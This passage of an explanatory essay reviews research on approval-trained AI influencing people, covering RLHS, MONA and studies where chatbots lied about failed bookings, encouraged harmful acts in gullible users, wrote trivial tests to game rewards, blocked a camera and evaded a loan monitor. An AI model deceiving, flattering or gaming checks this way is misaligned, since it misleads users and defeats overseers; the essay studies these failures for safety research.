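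The rule for beliefs forbids the AI from doing anything that is expected to increase the person's factual errors about matters that affect their preferences. Suppose the flat is damp, and the woman puts the chance of that at 30%. One standard measure of her error is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If flattering photographs lower her estimate to 5%, the error rises to about 0.90, which breaks the rule. But if the assistant keeps quiet and her estimate stays at 30%, her error hasn't increased, so the rule permits some of the silence that a fiduciary's duty of candour forbids.

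Under a third rule, the one most relevant to pressure, an AI that is unsure what someone wants should preserve their options. This would discourage the assistant from letting the other flats go. However, the rule becomes weaker as the AI grows more confident about what she wants, so it might do little to restrain an overconfident assistant.

Kanwal and Tran make the decisions about influence explicit, but leave others to choose the limits, the measure of distance and the baseline. They suggest that a human tutor might be the baseline for an educational AI. They concede that doing nothing is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, because that person's preferences may need to change.

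### An incentive is not yet a motive

None of these results shows that a trained system will try to change anyone. An influence incentive is a property of the best-scoring policies, and training may not find those policies. A system trained on ten-message conversations never receives a gain that takes 100 days to arrive. The system also needs a way to influence the person, and an assistant that can only forward listings can do little to make a woman like damp. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned at once, but this doesn't affect how it plays if it can't make the opponent resign.

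Carroll and colleagues also use "incentive" more broadly than most researchers do. Suppose an objective rewards an AI for acting as randomly as possible, and random behaviour happens to change people's preferences. They count this as an influence incentive, although the AI gains nothing from the change itself. They chose the broad definition because accidental influence can do harm too. But if someone blocks one kind of influence, only an AI that gains from changing people has a reason to look for another.

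Training can produce this behaviour without producing a motive for it. If flattering replies get higher ratings, the system will flatter more, whether or not it aims to affect its users' feelings. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

Users also ask for some influence. People use tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change, and an AI forbidden to affect anyone's state of mind couldn't teach. Designers sometimes want to influence the people who supply ratings. The 2025 paper *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* examines ways to bring raters' stated preferences closer to the mathematical model that training uses to interpret them, which could make the ratings more informative.

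But even when someone asks an AI to influence them, it can still have an incentive to influence them in a different way. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Although she asked the assistant to change her, she might have been horrified by this result when she made the request.

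Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a single correct objective for people whose preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic about finding acceptable compromises. Even without a theory of which preferences should count, people help friends who change their minds, and societies hold elections even though no voting rule satisfies every reasonable requirement.

The comparison with friends is weaker for an assistant that searches hard for a high score. A friend might exaggerate how nice the woman's flat is once or twice, but an assistant trained on millions of conversations could learn which exaggerations work on people like her.

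## Does judging earlier or later remove the gain from misleading?

An exaggeration about a flat raises the assistant's score only if the woman gives the score while she still believes it. A designer could ask her for the score later, once she has seen what the flat is like. Or the designer could ask her earlier and ignore the results, so that the assistant can't gain by making them look good. In 2025, two groups of researchers built training methods around these opposite ideas.

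In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have raters judge an AI's advice after seeing its results, because the AI can distort a rater's forecast of them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead have raters judge each action by the results they expect, and keep the actual results out of the score.

### Taking the forecast away from the rater

A rating given as soon as a conversation ends depends on the rater's forecast, which the AI has just been shaping. Liang and colleagues call this rating the *foresight value*. In simplified notation, it is

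V_foresight = E[U(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from b(z)

Here s is the state of the world after the conversation, such as whether the flat is damp. The woman's state of mind is z, her preferences are θ, and U(s, z; θ) is the benefit she can expect if she acts on z in that world. Her own beliefs about the world are b(z). The *hindsight value* differs only in where s comes from:

V_hindsight = E[U(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from P_W

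P_W is the estimate made by a separate model of the world, which doesn't see the conversation. Her state of mind still affects the hindsight value by determining which flat she takes, but it no longer affects the estimate of what that flat is like.

Suppose she would rate life in a dry flat 8 and life in a damp one 1, and a survey indicates a 90% chance that the flat is damp. The assistant can send flattering photographs, which lower her estimate of that chance to 10%, or it can tell her about the likely damp and offer the sound flat from plan B.

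| What the assistant sends | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering photographs | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 |
| The survey and the sound flat | 6 | 8 |

To collect real hindsight, researchers would have to let people rent damp flats and wait for them to complain, so Liang and colleagues simulate it. A language model predicts what the user would do after the conversation and what would happen as a result, and the rater sees this prediction before giving a score. They call the method *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS).

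The simulation doesn't have to be accurate to remove the gain from flattery. If it put the chance of damp at only 60%, the photographs would score 3.8, and changing them couldn't raise that score. But the assistant could still learn which flats the simulation overrates. If the simulation never predicted mould in basements, basement flats would score well however honestly the assistant described them.

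The rater also has to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if the simulation stops after N steps, the difference it shows between two policies is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ sets how much each later step counts and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. Suppose each step is a month that the woman can rate from 0 to 10, and γ is 0.9. Then the error can be as large as 48 points out of a possible 100 when N is 6, but only 7 when N is 24. A simulation that ended in September could miss most of the harm from a flat that turns damp in winter.

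### The shopping adviser

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on a chatbot that advises customers in an online shop. Each customer chooses among three products and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, though a feature may be unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask the chatbot about them.

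A larger language model simulated the customers and the results. It compared conversations from two shops and chose the better service, either straight away or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues call the second kind of feedback "partial hindsight". To check the simulated customers, they asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the model's choice of shop matched the majority every time.

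They measured true utility separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price that would have met the requirement, divided by the price paid. The table gives results for one of the chatbots, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
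| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but most of them bought the wrong thing. In one conversation, a customer bought a $1,010 television after the chatbot said it had 8K resolution, although the list didn't specify its resolution. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended a $1,438 television that did have 8K. The smaller simulator also gave a positive result, which supports the claim that a rough simulation can be enough.

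Partial hindsight left one kind of deception unpunished. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and found that the racks adjusted. The true utility was 770 ÷ 950, or 0.81, but the customer had no way of knowing it wasn't 1. Liang and colleagues report this as a failure case and attribute it to raters not learning about the products they didn't buy. The woman would be in the same position if her assistant never mentioned a better flat.

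### Two hundred shoppers

In a further test, 200 people each shopped with a chatbot trained either by RLHF on immediate feedback or by RLHS. They could ask about the required feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

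| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. Liang and colleagues found a significant correlation between that rating and true utility for the RLHS chatbot but not for the RLHF chatbot, so people's first impressions were more informative when the chatbot was more honest.

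This is good evidence that ratings given after the facts come out can expose false claims. It is much weaker evidence about lived experience. The shoppers were given their requirements, spent none of their own money and finished in about five minutes, so their tastes had little time to change.

The training also affected behaviour outside the shop. On tests for made-up facts, the original model scored 0.44 on average, the RLHF version 0.43 and the RLHS version 0.50. Differences on a sycophancy test were in the same direction but small. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simulated result may not capture a long process with many stages, and that people with different tastes and tolerance for risk will value the same result differently.

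### Scoring one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, worry about what an AI could do to make those results look good. They distinguish *single-step* reward hacks, in which one bad action earns a high reward, from *multi-step* hacks, which need at least two actions that earn the reward only together, such as disabling an alarm and then opening the safe.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages multi-step hacks because later rewards count towards earlier actions. In state s, it trains the AI to choose the action a that maximizes

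r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward and v(s′) is the total reward expected from the next state onwards. Farquhar and colleagues replace the second term:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

A(s, a) is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The AI optimizes one step, but the overseer looks further ahead, so the AI can still learn long plans if the overseer understands how each step helps. This method is called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. It turns the idea behind Christiano's approval-directed agents into a training method.

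Suppose the assistant finds a good flat on Monday. It can show it to the woman right away or hold it back until Friday, when she will be desperate and grateful. The Monday scores in this example already include her forecast.

| | Monday's score | Friday's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the flat on Monday | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Hold it back until Friday | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours holding the flat back, by 13 to 12. MONA trains Monday's action only on Monday's score, so it favours showing her the flat, by 6 to 4, even if nobody notices that her gratitude on Friday was manufactured.

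The incentive theorem in *MONA* generalizes this example using the path test that Everitt and colleagues applied to recommenders. The test traces the paths from an action to its reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these paths run from Monday's action through every later state and reward, but under MONA they run only through the next state, the immediate reward and the approval.

The approval is still on that list. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the AI can gain by making a human rater think an action will lead to something desirable. If the assistant tells the woman on Monday that waiting will get her a lower rent, holding the flat back may score 7 instead of 4 because she now expects that saving. MONA would then favour the delay too.

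An AI that relies on an overseer can do more than copy that overseer. If A(s, a) correctly forecasts how well an expert would do from the next state onwards, an AI that perfectly optimizes the MONA objective does at least as well as the expert. It can compare every available action, including some the expert wouldn't have tried. If A(s, a) instead perfectly forecasts how well the best possible continuation would do, the AI does as well as any policy could.

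### Easy tests and blocked cameras

In the first experiment in *MONA*, a language model had to turn a request in plain English into ten tests and then write a program. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write easy tests for its own code. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each checking that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came back as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The tests were correct and the program passed them all, but it couldn't sort anything because it returned every list unchanged.

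The MONA model's tests and programs were scored the same way as the ordinary model's. The only difference was that the program's score didn't count toward the reward for writing the tests, so the model gained nothing from that score by making the tests easy. It earned a lower measured reward than the ordinary model but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the training ten times with each method. They had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

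With MONA, the model could still cheat by writing a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer, because that hack needs only one step.

Another experiment used a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to push in only one. But it can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. For example, pushing in one box in 8 moves would earn 0.92, while blocking the camera and pushing in both in 25 moves would earn 1.75.

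Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. Farquhar and colleagues also started one agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack. But the approval was calculated from the ideal way to play, so it relied on already having the right answer. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the forecasts, the agent needed to plan more steps ahead to do the task well. With the right number of steps it could still avoid the hack, but a designer who can't recognize the hack wouldn't know how many steps to allow.

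In a third task, a model summarized each loan application, then made a decision from the summary alone. It wasn't supposed to use the applicant's nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to do so without alerting a monitor, but MONA didn't.

### When the results return to the score

Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they computed approval in the loan task. Instead of using a rater's forecast, they had a fixed copy of a model finish the task from each summary, and the score of its decision became the summary's approval. The agent in training still optimized only one step, and its own later actions couldn't affect the score. But the reward hacking returned, because the agent learned to write summaries that led the fixed model to make high-scoring decisions.

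They cite this in their reply to Liang and colleagues as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail. They think RLHS addresses sycophancy, a single-step hack, but that feedback based on results brings back the incentive for multi-step hacks. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they would rather use foresight and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving human raters better help.

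The loan result doesn't fully settle the argument against RLHS. The experimenters built the data so that using nationality improved the decision score, so any accurate measure of that score would have rewarded the hack. In the shop, the outcome measured was whether the customer got the feature they needed, which is much closer to what the designers wanted. But the dishwasher case has the same structure as the loan case, because the chatbot led the customer to a purchase that looked good afterwards, and the rating couldn't reflect what was wrong with it.

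The two methods also have intermediate forms. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer judges whether the action would help them finish the job themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on. The main experiments are meant to represent this.
3. A stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the prediction.
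4. The overseer finishes the job in a simulation, and the result supplies the score.
5. The AI finishes the job in a simulation.
6. The overseer watches what really happens and passes the rewards back, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

RLHS is closest to the fourth, since a simulated customer acts on the advice and the rater sees the result. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an AI rewarded this way can gain by nudging the overseer towards actions that complete a hack. Stronger forecasters have a related weakness, since traders in a prediction market might correctly predict that an action will earn a high reward without mentioning that it will do so by cheating.

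### False beliefs and changed wants

The formulas for foresight and hindsight value use the same θ, which represents the user's preferences. Liang and colleagues treat those preferences as fixed and correct only the estimate of what the world is like. That is reasonable when someone is choosing a dishwasher, since a short chat is unlikely to change whether they want adjustable racks.

In plan D, the messages change θ. The woman already knows about the damp when she gives the flat a 9, so showing her the results wouldn't change her rating. The designer could keep using her preferences from Monday, but that would bring back the problems of locking in a person's first preferences.

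MONA does better here because it removes the assistant's reason to plan such a campaign. Its first message gets no credit for a rating of 9 six months later. However, a message about the charm of old brick may please her on the day it arrives. If each message gets a high rating on its own, training will encourage all of them, and she may end up loving the damp flat even though the assistant had no incentive to bring that about. An overseer might also foresee the change and approve of it. MONA leaves that decision to the overseer and doesn't determine which kinds of influence the overseer ought to approve.

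The table compares the two methods on four things the assistant could do.

| What the assistant does | Rating after results (RLHS) | One-step rating on a forecast (MONA) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the damp | No gain once the rater learns of it | Gain if the rater doesn't know |
| Never mentions a better flat | Gain unless the results include that flat | Gain if the rater doesn't know of it |
| Sends messages until she likes the damp flat | Gain if she rates with her new tastes | Her later rating gives no gain to earlier messages |
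| Holds listings back until she is desperate | Gain if relief raises her rating | Her later relief gives no gain to the delay |

The third and fourth rows depend on the size of a step. If the assistant wrote all thirty messages of plan D as a single action, MONA would offer no protection against their combined effect. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, and admit that this might severely restrict a very capable AI.

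### Choosing between them

RLHS suits advice about a single decision whose result people can soon check, such as a purchase. A customer can tell that a product lacks the promised feature without understanding how the chatbot chose its words. RLHS suits a long project less well because the AI has more opportunities to influence the result, the evidence of it or the person judging it.

MONA suits work in which people can follow each of an AI's many actions, but the AI could tamper with the final measure. However, it also discourages good plans that nobody understands. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an AI trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move. They wrote in 2025 that existing systems probably didn't need MONA, and recommended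 better monitoring first.

The MONA paper also doesn't claim that the method guarantees safety. An action that looks good in the short term may happen to set up a later hack. MONA removes a reward for planning such hacks, but an AI that acquired goals in some other part of its training could still plan them.

A designer might hope to combine the two methods by training the forecaster on results, then training the AI one step at a time on the forecaster's approval. Raters would learn from old cases how often "slightly musty" had meant mould, then judge new listings before anyone moved in. To keep the AI from controlling what the raters learn, the old cases would have to come from situations it couldn't influence. The raters would also need facts from someone other than the AI, including about the flats it didn't recommend.

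Even this could go wrong if the forecaster learned only from final ratings. It might find that tenants who received daily messages about old brick tended to rate their flats a 9, and so score the messages highly. Someone would have to examine how the good ratings were produced and mark some of them as unacceptable.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried a learned forecaster in the grid with the boxes. One model predicted the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another the chance that it belonged to the hack, and Heath used the difference between the two as the approval. The comparison figures for ordinary reinforcement learning and for exact approval come from data released with the original experiment.

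| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it also failed at the task most of the time. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. An agent that can barely push a box has little chance to block a camera with it, so the 0% hacking rate may reflect incompetence. The forecaster also learned from examples that identified the hack, which an overseer who couldn't recognize it wouldn't have.

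Better help for human raters might close some of the gap that MONA leaves at the present step. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that most of their team's effort on oversight now goes into debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a judge find mistakes. In a study of fact-checking, the team found that evidence gathered by an AI helped raters a lot, but raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and confidence could trust it too much and become less accurate. An AI that explains its plan to a MONA overseer could cause the same problem, and Farquhar and colleagues had already warned that such explanations can make single-step hacks more likely.

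Checking whether each of the AI's statements is true wouldn't be enough either. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made language models more indifferent to the truth. It also reports that *paltering*, or misleading someone with true statements, became more common when models reasoned step by step before answering. An assistant could palter by sending the woman genuine photographs of the flat, all taken in August.

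## What language models trained on people's approval have done

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval teaches a model to influence the people who rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users. Each round of training used ratings of the latest version's replies.

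They ran this in four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful the user badly wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking travel | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim that it had succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Users who took the risk enjoyed it and rated later replies higher | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
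| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The chatbot picked up these habits within a few rounds of training, and they grew more extreme as training continued. Travellers couldn't see when a booking had failed, so they gave the chatbot a good rating straight away if it lied and said the booking had worked. Sometimes, instead of lying, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Google's Gemma 2 models behaved similarly, including one more than three times the size of the chatbot's model.

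The experimenters had created users who rewarded such replies, so the high scores aren't surprising. They admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, because taking the risk always turned out to be enjoyable. But the chatbot's replies were almost all harmless at first, and training still turned up harmful ones, even though it could find them only by sampling replies at random.

### Two users in a hundred

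Most people who tell a chatbot about their drinking probably wouldn't reward it for suggesting another drink, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Background notes described some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Only the gullible users rewarded harmful encouragement. When 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It could still tell the two groups apart when the notes didn't call anyone gullible.

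A hypothetical example shows why this gets more approval. Suppose independent users approve of honest advice 90% of the time and of encouragement 10%, while gullible users approve of honest advice 20% of the time and of encouragement 90%.

| The chatbot's policy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 20% = 88.6% |
| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6% |
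| Encourages only gullible users | 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 90% = 90% |

Targeting the gullible users gives the best score, but it raises overall approval by only 1.4 points, so a company watching the average would have little reason to investigate. An auditor who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing no gullible users.

Public tests for toxic language and *sycophancy* (telling people what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests) didn't expose the problem either. The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored about the same on these tests as it had before training.

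Williams and colleagues also took a chatbot trained in the therapy setting and had it write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although written reasoning was never scored during training. They call this "motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who find justifications for what they already want to do. They add that a model's written reasoning may not show how it arrived at its reply.

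### Filtering out the lies

One attempted remedy was to mix ordinary safety data in with the user ratings. Even when the safety data made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might think the remedy had worked.

Filtering helped more. Another language model removed conversations it judged harmful, so that the chatbot wouldn't learn from them. Many of the filters the experimenters tried reduced harmful behaviour, but none was best in every setting. In the booking setting, a filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk travellers out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch. Travellers will discover a false booking by the time they reach the airport, but they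 may never suspect anything if the chatbot persuades them to stay at home because of the weather.

The main weakness of this work is that its users were simulated. Testing on real people would have meant letting a chatbot encourage their drug use. Williams and colleagues reply that the typical simulated user doesn't need to be realistic, as long as a small share of real users would reward harmful replies. For evidence about real people, they point to an RLHF experiment that another team ran at about the same time.

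### Raters who approved of more wrong answers

In that experiment, from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people checked a model's work before and after training. For one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the other task, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it.

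The story model's rewards came from two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general ratings of chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing two easy tests.

| Training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
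| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of more answers, although the models had barely become more accurate. With the specific reward, raters did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. The story model still invented evidence after training, but more convincingly. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed the few tests that raters wrote for them. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't trying less hard.

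In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results and found serious problems. The results had looked like strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, and Carroll was one of the researchers who had cited the experiment in support of the work on simulated users.

The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it classified 86–88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without the story, so they had no way to tell a true argument from a merely plausible one.

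Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, this time giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also used a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from giving the full story to both the model and the reward model.

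Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests on human raters, the training with the specific reward, or the programming task, where the code had cut short about a third of the problems. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model's information was deliberately limited, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the original paper doesn't mention limiting the information.

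The raters in the original experiment did approve of more wrong answers. But the model usually couldn't know the right answer and its judge couldn't check, so the model could improve almost nothing except its arguments. The experiment didn't test a case like plan C, where the assistant knows about the damp and hides it. The repeat gives some reason for optimism, because once the model and its judge both had the facts, the model scored better by answering correctly.

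### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues say that models in real products have already learned to mislead people for approval because they were trained on users' ratings. This happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then a main model behind ChatGPT.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that, among several other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as trying to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

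OpenAI's standard tests of the new version had generally looked good. The company had also run A/B tests, comparing the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh favourable results against a few people's unease. It launched the new version, and later called this the wrong decision.

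OpenAI completed the release by Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thought the changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may together have made the model more sycophantic, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the problem came from the ratings. The episode is better evidence about the A/B test, which measured what people thought of the model as they used it, because a version that did well on that test lasted only four days.

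### Why agreement wins the comparison

An experiment published the following year suggests why users might prefer such a model. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often, on average, than people did.

One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Another test gave the models descriptions of potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Of the replies that took a clear position, 47% endorsed the act.

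Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on 2,405 people. In each experiment, some people received replies that endorsed their side of a conflict, while others received replies that disapproved of it. The 2025 preprint reported two of the experiments, with 1,604 people, and the journal version adds the one that varied the supposed source of the advice.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
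|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | 62% higher after endorsement | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with replies said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a conflict of their own | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The style of the replies did not significantly affect these results. People who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less than people who thought it came from a human, but it influenced them just as much.

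People also rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar advice. A developer who A/B tested the two kinds of reply would therefore pick the endorsing ones. Many participants described the endorsing AI as objective or fair, so they don't seem to have seen its replies as flattery.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement. So the disapproving replies may account for some of the difference. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some people may have been right to feel more confident. The experiments measured what people said they would do after a single conversation, and all the participants lived in the United States.

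The 11 models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer models have since surpassed. The measurements also don't show where the models' sycophancy came from. People agree with each other in much of the text that language models learn from, so a model could be somewhat sycophantic before anyone trains it on approval.

### Approval and regret in real conversations

Cheng's participants rated the advice immediately. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of how real users felt after acting on what an AI told them. They studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations and summarize common patterns.

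They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that

- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or
- their actions go against their values.

A single conversation rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would move the user in one of these directions. If an AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, the conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs, whether or not the user acts on the delusion. The researchers counted the disempowerment as *actualized* if the conversation also contained signs that it had happened, such as regret or an action that relied on a false belief.

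Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

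The AI rarely distorted beliefs by inventing facts. More often, users asked it to confirm something they already suspected, it agreed emphatically, and they built on its answer.

To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers took another sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
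|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions | Above average for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment or taken an action that wasn't true to their values | Well below average |

What the users wrote helps explain the low ratings. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of the messages led to rejection or made a conflict worse.

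In another group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, such as coordinated surveillance by the police or intelligence agencies. They ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and lost money. But most of them went on believing, and some thanked the AI for what they thought it had revealed.

Immediate approval would be a poor guide to all of these conversations, because people liked the ones that put them at risk. Later endorsement would help with the drafted messages, since the sender soon saw the reply and changed their mind. It would help much less with the conspiracies, because a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him may never find out he was wrong, as the woman in the damp flat does when she moves in. He might rate the AI even higher six months later.

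False beliefs may also be the larger problem. The researchers found signs of them in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations, and signs of actions against the user's values in 0.018%. A developer who learned mostly from complaints would correct the drafted messages and might reinforce the false beliefs.

This evidence has several weaknesses. Regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify actions against a user's values, which partly explains why those conversations had low ratings. They also saw each conversation separately, so the figures leave out anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude, and anyone who stopped believing in a conspiracy after talking to a friend. People chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply.

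The researchers also found that conversations with disempowerment potential became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't determine the cause. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but people may also have grown more willing to tell an AI about their problems, or different people may have started giving ratings.

### Siding with the grader

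Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning with automated graders, such as programs that test whether code works. This training doesn't involve a person's approval, but it could still teach a model to care about whatever supplies the reward, and the model might then treat a human judge the same way.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3. A model that follows its grader is hard to distinguish from one that follows its developers, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling a model that the grader and developers disagree doesn't work well as a test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it took the situation for a test and sided with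 the users.

They therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader favoured a certain coding style and users disliked it. The documents for another copy reversed the two preferences. If R is how often a copy uses that style, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants it, users don't) − R(users want it, grader doesn't)

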